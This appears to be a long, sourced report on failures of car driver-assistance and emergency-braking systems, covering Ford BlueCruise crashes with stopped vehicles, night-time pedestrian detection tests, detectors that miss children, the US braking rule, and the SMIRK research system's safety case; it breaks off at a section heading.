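According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or faster, because of possible false detections at long distances. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) puts the threshold at 65 mph (105 km/h). Neither agency explains the difference.

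The rule applies only to vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving. Cruise control can still slow down for a car that brakes to a halt in view, as cars often do when a motorway queue forms. Ford told the NTSB it was concerned about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge supports, and about how sudden braking would affect surrounding traffic.

Emergency braking is a separate function that works up to the car's top speed, but it brakes only when the combined radar and camera data reach the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. A false alarm would be more dangerous here than in cruise control because emergency braking is harder. At high speed, a Ford in hands-free mode will therefore brake only at this confidence level for a vehicle that was already stationary when the sensors first detected it.

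### Two crashes in eight days

BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), while a camera checks whether they are watching the road. Both crashes happened at night and involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode.

On 24 February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at that speed. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the navigation screen, and his final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. The car had twice alerted him to watch the road, the second time eight seconds before impact.

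Emergency braking was switched on in the San Antonio crash, but the system never requested braking. The module that should have stored the radar and camera detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module may have lost power. Without that record, investigators cannot tell whether the system detected the Honda but did not respond, or never detected it.

On 3 March, another Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra at 117 km/h in roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 72 km/h. According to the police, the Elantra's driver had stopped to help a disabled Toyota Prius in front of it. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and she was probably using a phone. In this case, the module stored the last two seconds before impact.

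| Time before impact | What the combined radar and camera data showed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle, in six readings in a row |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle 8 metres ahead, confidence 0 |
| Impact | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0, with a collision warning requested |

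The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had swerved around the stopped cars. The Elantra was then about 64 metres from the Ford, but it did not appear in the data until the two cars were 15 metres apart. A low-resolution picture stored one second before impact shows the Elantra in the lane ahead, although the camera software detected no threat. The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar, and that radar evidence alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. Even full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed by no more than about 14 km/h.

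The cut-off in the cruise control explains only part of what happened. Both Fords were above the threshold by either agency's figure, so cruise control would not have responded to a stationary vehicle even if the sensors had detected it early. But in Philadelphia, the recorded detection came too late for any braking to prevent the crash. The published data do not show whether the radar received earlier echoes from the Elantra that the software discarded.

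Speed also mattered, because at the posted 72 km/h (45 mph) the cut-off would not have applied, and the Ford's driver could have seen the Elantra clearly for almost eight seconds instead of about five, if no other car blocked the view. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows posted speed limits, but BlueCruise does not require it, and drivers can set it as much as 20 mph above the limit. In these roadworks, that would have allowed 65 mph, still above the 62 mph threshold in NHTSA's account.

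### Is a false slowdown worse than a missed car?

Ford's choice has a statistical basis, because stopped vehicles in a motorway lane are much rarer than bridges and signs. As with Tesla's visibility alerts, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one if only one in 1,000 stationary objects that seem to be in the car's path were a stopped vehicle. At that rate, a driver who passes 20 bridges and signs an hour would have a false slowdown every five hours on average.

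Whether that is too many depends on how much harm each error does. If the only aim were to minimise harm, the car should brake whenever hitting a stopped car would be more than ten times as bad as a false slowdown. At 120 km/h, such a collision is surely much worse than that. The Tesla inquiry supports this, since almost 26,000 complaints about false slowdowns included no known crash, whereas the two Ford crashes killed three people. The comparison is rough, because the Tesla drivers were alert enough to press the accelerator, and complaints do not measure how often either error occurs.

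False alarms can also do harm indirectly, by leading drivers to switch a system off. This is a serious concern for emergency braking, which research has found reduces crashes, but less so for cruise control and lane centring. The NTSB cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, that compared cars with level 2 systems to similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The level 2 systems did not lower crash rates. A driver who stops using BlueCruise out of annoyance but keeps emergency braking on may therefore lose little more than convenience.

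Ford also had options besides ignoring stationary objects or braking hard for all of them. When the evidence is weak, a car could ease off the accelerator and alert the driver, which would do little harm if the object turned out to be a bridge. At 120 km/h, slowing by 20 km/h lowers the energy of a later impact by about 30%. Another option is to limit hands-free driving to speeds below the point at which cruise control stops responding to stationary objects. That would make the system less useful on roads where traffic travels at 110 km/h or more, and driving slower than the surrounding traffic creates its own risks.

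In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Ford to justify any speed thresholds that restrict braking and to describe the alternatives it had considered. The answers would help show whether Ford based its threshold on measured error rates or chose it less rigorously.

Ford told the NTSB that its handling of false detections was consistent with the industry. It also said it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking systems that combine radar and cameras to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. That may well be true of cars built in 2022. But the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP now includes tests in which a car on cruise control approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h. Cars may not pass these tests, especially at night, but the testers evidently think it is reasonable to expect a response at such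 speeds.

The limitation fits both categories in ISO 21448. The sensors could not reliably distinguish a stopped car at long range, which is a performance insufficiency. Ford then wrote a rule that left stopped cars to the driver and emergency braking. If that rule was inadequate, it was an insufficiency of specification. Deleting the rule would bring back the false braking.

### What drivers knew, and what they were watching

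A limitation like this is easier to defend if drivers know about it. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, reported a concern that carmakers explain such limits only in manuals that many people do not read in full. The Mach-E's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but even someone who read it carefully would not learn that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed.

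Experience can mislead drivers too. BlueCruise slows for moving traffic many times on an ordinary trip, and a driver cannot see that a stopped car is a different problem for the system. NHTSA found a pattern in complaints from owners of Fords with various versions of the technology. They had expected cruise control to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, and when it did not, they had to brake hard unless the car's collision-avoidance system intervened. The agency reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, but not all of them involved this problem.

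The camera that checks the driver also had weaknesses. It gave an alert after the driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In San Antonio, the driver could therefore look at the screen for most of the final five seconds without a further alert. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as watching the road. When NTSB investigators had someone in a similar car hold a phone above the steering wheel and look at it, the system consistently classified the person as looking at the windscreen.

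### The NTSB's findings and Ford's reply

In findings published on 31 March 2026, the NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers' failure to respond, which stemmed partly from overreliance on the automation. For the San Antonio crash, it also named the Ford system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing cause. For the Philadelphia crash, it instead cited the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise.

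The Mach-E had performed well in safety-rating tests, but none of the tests with a stopped car went faster than 80 km/h (50 mph). From September 2029, a new federal standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and to at least activate at up to 90 mph (145 km/h). The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph (63 km/h) if it began braking at the distance required to stop from 62 mph. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% for one at 39 mph. The standard does not guarantee this benefit, because it does not specify how much a car must slow down when travelling above 62 mph.

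The board recommended that Ford keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could turn it off. It also called for tighter limits on speeding and better driver monitoring. These recommendations apply only to new vehicles. The board asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record what level 2 systems detect and do, which would prevent another gap like the one in San Antonio. On 14 April 2026, the NTSB wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about the recommendations to his department, which include guidelines that would set maximum speeds for these systems based on what they can handle.

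According to the trade publication WardsAuto, Ford replied that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. The investigators found no mechanical defects in either car, but the board's finding about San Antonio does not depend on a defective part, so Ford's reply does not address it.

CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026) reports that Ford also called alcohol a key factor and said it was seriously considering the recommendations. Alcohol clearly mattered in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, however, it was the driver of the stopped Honda who had been drinking. The drinking may explain why the Honda was there, but it doesn't explain why the Ford failed to brake for it.

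CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* reports that the NTSB heard at its hearing that a newer version of BlueCruise would not have prevented either crash. NHTSA said at the time that three investigations into BlueCruise were pending. One is the engineering analysis it opened in January 2025, which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es and is meant to establish how well drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits.

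## Pedestrians in the dark, in reflective clothing, and children

A pedestrian at night is harder for emergency braking to handle than a stopped car, because a person is smaller and can step into the lane a second or two before the car arrives. Traffic crashes killed an estimated 7,314 pedestrians in the United States in 2023, and more than three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen after dark, according to AASHTO Journal, a news service for state transport departments. Road workers and many runners wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them sooner, but on a test track, two of three cars did not brake at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

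### A dummy in four outfits

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult-sized dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black trousers with a highly reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on its limbs and joints. The researchers set the crosswalk lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. They used low beams, and also tested high beams with the dummy in black on the unlit road.

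They made up to three runs from each side in each condition, and ended the runs early if two in a row produced almost no braking or an almost complete stop. The figures below, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), show how much of its speed the car lost, on average, before reaching the dummy. At 0% the car hit the dummy at full speed, and at 100% it stopped in time.

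| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |
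| Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | Not tested |
| Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88% of its 59, while the Forester hit it once in 53 runs. Braking made some of these collisions much milder. With the dummy in black clothing at 20 lux, for example, the CX-5 cut its speed by 84%, from 40 km/h to about 6 km/h.

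Each figure is an average of six runs at most, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, so the CR-V's results with white clothing are weak evidence that extra light made it worse. The result for the reflective strips is firmer, because neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed in any of those runs, from either side or at any light level.

IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced" for night-time pedestrian braking and the Forester "superior", the top grade. It had not rated the CX-5. The dummies in that rating test always wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly, and recommend that testers vary the clothing.

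### Why a brighter person might be harder to detect

Ordinary cloth scatters light in all directions, but reflective strips send most of it back towards the headlights. The camera sits close enough to the headlights to receive much of this light, so the strips can look hundreds of times as bright as the black cloth around them. Overexposure, as with glare, is therefore one possible explanation. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the body disappears into the dark background.

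Kidd and Spivey suggest instead that the systems may have registered separate segments rather than a whole person. People easily recognise a walker from a few bright points moving at the knees, ankles and elbows, which is why researchers recommend putting reflective strips there. A detector that relies on the outline of a body would find only short bright bars with gaps between them.

The training data may also have included too few people wearing reflective strips. Few pedestrians wear them, and night-time pictures of those who do must be rarer still. This explanation overlaps with the one about the broken outline, because an unusual outline is mainly a problem for a detector that has not learned it.

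The jacket has a much larger reflective area than the strips but preserves the shape of a torso. On the unlit road, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 53% for the jacket, by 30% for plain black clothing and not at all for the strips. If overexposure were the only cause, the jacket should have been at least as hard to detect as the strips. A broken outline therefore seems more likely for the CX-5, although the two materials may not have been equally bright. The CR-V did not slow for either the jacket or the strips, so its results fit any of the explanations.

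Both cars that failed have radar as well as a camera, and clothing makes little difference to a radar echo. But radar cannot help if the software requires the camera to confirm a pedestrian before braking. The Forester has no forward radar. Its software compares the pictures from two side-by-side cameras, and can measure the distance to a solid object without first classifying it as a person. That may be why it did so well, though this was not tested.

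Kidd and Spivey recorded each car's motion, the view ahead and the dashboard display. They did not have the frames that the car's software processed, its detection scores or its list of objects, so they could not determine why a car did not slow down. The software might even have detected the dummy, but with too little confidence to brake.

Further track tests could use strips of matt white cloth in the same places, which would break up the outline without overexposing the camera. If the cars still failed to brake, overexposure could not be the whole cause. But testing different clothing would not show whether the outline is inherently difficult to recognise or merely unfamiliar, because that requires changing the training data.

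A manufacturer could first save the raw frames and check whether the body was still distinguishable between the strips. It could then train two copies of the detector with the same number of extra night-time images, but only one copy's images would include people in reflective strips. If only that copy detected the dummy in new recordings, the cause would be a training gap. If the frames contained no trace of the body, the remedy might have to be a camera that can record a wider range of brightness.

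Kidd and Spivey left open whether real workwear, which has strips on bright orange or yellow cloth, would cause the same failure. Vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year in the United States from 2020 to 2024. AAA (2025), an American motoring organisation, tested high-visibility workwear with a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 models, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3, also at 40 km/h. According to AASHTO Journal, the effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so the problem is not limited to strips on black clothing. Night-time braking has generally improved, however, with avoidance in AAA's night tests rising from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025).

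### Detectors that miss children

Published detectors are easier to study than the closed systems in cars, because researchers can run them on any image and check each output. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2023) tested eight published detectors on 8,311 street images from four public datasets (CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity). Four were general object detectors, such as YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and four were specialised for pedestrians. The team labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age group, 16,070 by gender and 3,513 by skin tone, then calculated the miss rate, which is the share of people in each group that a detector failed to find.

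The eight detectors missed an average of 44% of children and 24% of adults, and all of them missed children more often. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26% of children but only 5% of adults, so a detector with a good overall score can still miss children about five times as often as adults. On average, the detectors performed worse for everyone in the dark.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
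|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The night-time figures for children come from a small sample. The published percentages imply that 71 of the 591 labelled children in the images appear at night. One detector's night-time miss rate of 55% therefore has a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough to show that the detectors miss children more often than adults at night, but not to show that the gap is wider at night than by day.

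The paper's finding on skin tone changed between versions. An earlier version reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, by 7.1 points in daylight and 9.7 at night. King's College London publicised that result in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. In the latest version, the average miss rates are almost equal, at 30.2% for lighter-skinned and 29.7% for darker-skinned people, while the gap between children and adults hardly changed. The evidence on skin tone is mixed, because *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that research detectors were less accurate for people with darker skin.

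These miss rates don't apply directly to cars on sale. The detectors date from 2015 to 2021, and Li and colleagues tested them on single images, whereas a car combines many frames and often several sensors. A manufacturer's detector may also have been trained on far more images. But unless manufacturers publish comparable miss rates, outsiders cannot tell whether their detectors still miss children more often than adults.

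### Few pixels or few examples

A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. For a simple camera, a person's height in the image is

*h* = *fH*/*d*,

where *H* is the person's real height, *d* the distance and *f* the focal length expressed in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 35 metres. A child 1.10 metres tall reaches that size only at 22 metres. The 13 metres between these points are more than the roughly 10 metres that a car travelling at 40 km/h needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s². This is a sensing limit, which a sharper camera can ease but extra training images cannot remove.

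Children are also rare in street images. Li and colleagues' labels include about 33 adults for every child, and if training images have a similar mix, a detector is trained on few examples of children's proportions and movements. More pictures of children could close this training gap, which a sharper camera would leave largely in place.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, and show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to take up little of the image. This supports their explanation but does not rule out a shortage of training examples. A better test would compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, such as the child at 22 metres and the adult at 35. If the detectors missed both equally often, size would explain the gap. Any remaining difference would point to the training data or something else about children's appearance.

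To check whether an imbalance between adults and children had distorted their results, the researchers randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data. The gap remained. But a miss rate is calculated within each group, so randomly removing adults should hardly change it. The detectors also stayed the same, so this check cannot show how more children in the training data would have affected the gap.

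Some of the gap may come from the scoring method. A detection counts only if the overlap between its box and the correct box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. If a detector places the box for a figure 20 pixels wide and 50 high six pixels too far to the right and six too low, the overlap is 45%, so the person counts as missed. With the same error on a figure three times as wide and high, the overlap is 76%. A car might brake correctly in both cases, because its software would still have an object in roughly the right place.

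All the labelled figures were at least 50 pixels tall, which is usually enough for a human to recognise a person in a clear picture. Many of the daytime misses therefore probably happened because the detector made poor use of the image, not because of an absolute sensing limit. Training with more small figures might help. At night, a figure of the same size can have so little contrast that the image doesn't contain enough information to detect it.

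### Crashes by day and by night

Track tests and image collections do not show how many crashes the systems prevent. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Cicchino (2022) examined police-reported crashes of car models with optional pedestrian braking. One analysis compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. Another compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect, which helps account for differences in how much and where owners drive.

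Cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, according to RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids*. Cicchino found no difference between cars with and without the system at night without artificial light. This group of crashes was smaller, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit, and AAA's results suggest that newer cars may do better. But the finding is consistent with the track tests, in which the CR-V did not slow for a dummy in black on an unlit road unless its high beams were on.

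Two employees of the lidar maker Velodyne considered this weakness under ISO 21448 in Mobility Engineering's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach*. They argued that if pedestrian braking fails in the dark, the manufacturer should either improve it or exclude darkness from its operational design domain, perhaps by selling it as "Daytime PAEB" (pedestrian automatic emergency braking). Velodyne stood to gain if manufacturers improved their systems by adding lidar. An accurate label would help buyers but do little for pedestrians, who cannot tell which kind of car is coming. Switching the function off at night would be worse, because it would also remove the braking that works on lit streets.

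### The US braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require cars to avoid stationary vehicles and also covers pedestrians. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small ones have another year, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

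On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. As Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency completes the rulemaking, although the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision.

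NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Land Line quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would then be barred from selling them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The carmakers' trade association has opposed the standard itself and challenged it in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

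The Forester, a car from 2023, stopped for pedestrians in the dark at 40 km/h in almost every run, which weakens the case for delaying the low-speed requirements. The results provide less evidence about 72 km/h, where braking at 6 m/s² takes 33 metres instead of 10 and the system has to detect the person from much further away. Delaying only the higher-speed requirements would fit this evidence better than moving the whole deadline.

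The proposal would also set procedures for checking that a braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Such a check would not reveal that a CR-V cannot respond to reflective strips if all its parts were working.

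## An open pedestrian-braking system and the gaps in its training data

The Honda and Mazda that did not brake for reflective strips run on closed software, so Kidd and Spivey could only suggest causes. SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians, can be examined more closely because its developers published the code, the test results and a complete safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's stated use is limited to driving in a simulator called ESI Pro-SiVIC.

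RISE, a Swedish research institute, built SMIRK with several engineering companies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system's learned component met all its safety requirements, but the paper's tables also show a serious weakness. In the final test images, a step meant to prevent false braking removed almost all false detections within 80 metres but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. More than nine in ten of the added misses involved one figure, a construction worker who did not appear in the training data.

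### From a radar echo to full braking

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and its software calculates the time to collision with each one. When that time drops below 4 seconds, the software checks the camera image. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, this happens 78 metres from a stationary person. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop from that speed, which leaves a wide margin if the person is already in view.

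The latest camera image goes to a detector based on YOLOv5, a widely used object-recognition network. Whatever the radar has found, SMIRK does not brake unless the detector finds a possible pedestrian with a score of at least 0.448 out of 1.

A detection then has to pass two checks, which the developers call a safety cage. The first uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and tries to redraw it. It receives the part of the image around the detected figure, stretched to a standard shape, and reduces it to 1,024 numbers. Because the developers trained it on SMIRK's training images, it should redraw familiar figures well and unfamiliar objects badly. The software measures the error as

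*E* = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *xᵢ* is a pixel value in the original picture, *yᵢ* is the same pixel in the redrawn one, and *n* is the number of values compared. If *E* exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike the data on which the model was trained, and does not brake.

The second check applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes with full force.

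The safety cage can prevent braking but cannot trigger it. If fog hides a pedestrian from the detector, the autoencoder does not run. An earlier version analysed the whole image, which looked promising for recognising nightfall or heavy fog. But the background filled so much of the picture that the autoencoder's error was almost the same for a person and a geometric shape, so the developers switched to analysing the cropped figure.

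The safety cage guards against false braking but not against missed pedestrians, although the developers required protection against both hazards. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver could still brake, whereas a driver could do almost nothing about false braking. Relying on the driver is optimistic, because SMIRK matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian and is therefore unlikely to brake. Some protection against false braking is still reasonable, since full braking at 70 km/h is much more dangerous than the slowdowns in the Tesla complaints.

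### One pedestrian on an empty road

The developers kept SMIRK's operational design domain very small so they could complete a safety case for it. The domain covers single-lane country roads with clear markings, through open fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. False braking could not cause a rear-end collision in this domain because nobody is driving behind, so the safety cage would be more useful on busier roads.

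The main numerical requirements, and the results on the final test images, were as follows.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed detections within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

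SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least 10 images a second. It met both requirements easily, and its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres.

The last row of the table uses a limit of 3%, but the written requirement allows a pedestrian to be missed more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences. Borg and colleagues do not explain the change. With rejection switched on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

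The misses also came in clusters. With rejection, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 1.9% of images showing one within 80 metres. Two or more misses occurred in 2.3% of the sequences, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if misses had occurred at random.

### Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Developers first identify the hazards the learned component must prevent and turn them into requirements. They then assemble the data, train the model, test it on images not used in training, and finally test it inside the whole system. Each stage ends with a written argument that supports a broad claim with narrower ones, and those with evidence. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other items for this purpose.

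When a test fails, developers may return to an earlier stage, such as the data stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error and keeps this loop.

For SMIRK, the claim that the data are good enough rests on four qualities.

| Quality | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Images show roads within the design domain, from the car's viewpoint, with no more than one pedestrian |
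| Complete | Images cover every type of pedestrian in the domain, from all angles, at 10 to 100 metres and from standing to running |
| Balanced | Images represent both sexes and different ages fairly, and some contain no pedestrian |
| Accurate | Each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large |

The developers generated their images with scripts. Each of eight human figures appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, 4,928 in total. Five grey geometric shapes crossed the road in 20 scenarios each. The developers then divided the figures and shapes among three data sets.

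| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Final verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This division makes the final test demanding because a detector cannot score well by memorising particular figures. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the final test, which adds some independence.

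The data are complete and balanced only when all eight pedestrian figures are counted together. Borg and colleagues compare their overall mix of 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women with Swedish accident statistics. However, the training data contained only two men and one woman, with no children or road workers, although both belong to the design domain. A data set can therefore meet the written requirements as a whole even if the part used for training does not.

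### What the rejection step cost

The detector alone produced 330 false detections in 158,066 images within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate. The developers had chosen the 0.448 threshold to meet the limit on their tuning images, which contained cylinders but no pyramids. The threshold did not keep false detections within the limit on the new shapes.

The autoencoder reduced the 330 false detections to 23. It rejected every cube and pyramid, so the remaining cases were real pedestrians with inaccurate bounding boxes, and braking for them would be correct.

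In the same images, misses rose from 210 to 2,972, so each false detection removed came with nine additional misses. All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres.

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with rejection | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

Borg and colleagues label the first group "males", but the construction worker is the only man in the verification data. The detector recognised him in all but 54 of about 68,000 images, but the autoencoder then rejected more than 2,500 of those detections.

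All three figures went through the same scenarios, so each appears in roughly 31,000 of the images within 50 metres. SMIRK missed the worker in about 2,600 of these, or more than 8%, which is above the 7% limit. It passes only because the average includes the woman and the child. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and this result casts doubt on whether it does.

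The paper does not discuss the worker's result. It identifies children as the most difficult group and shows that SMIRK stays within its limits for them. Its record of known errors covers figures at the edge of the image, distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at close range. The poor close-range performance probably contributed to the worker's result, since all the added misses were within 50 metres. But the autoencoder rejected the woman and the child far less often, although they came just as close.

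The worker being new to the autoencoder isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the internal test also used two unfamiliar adults, and rejection added only 21 misses for both together. The worker must have looked much stranger than they did, and his workwear is the obvious explanation. The developers could check this by giving him another figure's clothes and repeating the scenarios, which is far easier in a simulator than on a test track.

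An autoencoder measures how unfamiliar a picture is, not whether it shows a person. Related methods have the same difficulty. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that existing techniques often confuse rare but known kinds of object with unknown ones. In ISO's terms, SMIRK has a functional insufficiency, and a person in workwear a short distance ahead is probably its triggering condition. Nothing is broken, since the developers intended the autoencoder to reject what does not resemble its training data.

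Adding the worker to the training data would probably help, but it would use up one of only eight figures. The developers would then need a new figure to test whether the autoencoder had learned to accept workwear in general or only this worker.

Whole-system tests did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the worker, and did so again when the developers repeated them with small random changes. Even if the autoencoder rejected the worker on first sight in 8% of approaches, all eight runs with the worker would still succeed about half the time.

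### One rejection is final

SMIRK follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the autoencoder rejects an object in one image, SMIRK ignores that object from then on, even if every later image looks normal.

The rule makes false braking less likely. Suppose a cone has a 5% chance of passing the check in any one image. Without the rule, it would be checked 40 times over 4 seconds at 10 images a second, and the probability of passing at least once would be 87%. With the rule, a rejection in the first image is final, so the probability is 5%.

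For a pedestrian, the effect is reversed. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.1 metres between images, so trying again after wrongly rejecting a pedestrian would use up very little distance. The rule does not allow a second attempt, so the car does not brake at all.

The danger depends on how far away the object is at the first check. At a closing speed above 45 km/h, an object 4 seconds away is more than 50 metres away, and rejection added no misses at that distance in the verification images. The first check happens within 50 metres if the car is slower or if the pedestrian steps out late. The driver also has the least time to react when the pedestrian steps out late.

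A less drastic approach is to combine several images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a sign detector for aircraft that confirms a sign if enough of 12 images contain a detection, in any order, so one bad image has little effect. At SMIRK's rate, 12 images take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 23 metres. That would still leave enough room to stop for a person first detected at 78 metres, but not for someone who appears 40 metres ahead.

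### Image edges, distant children and close-ups

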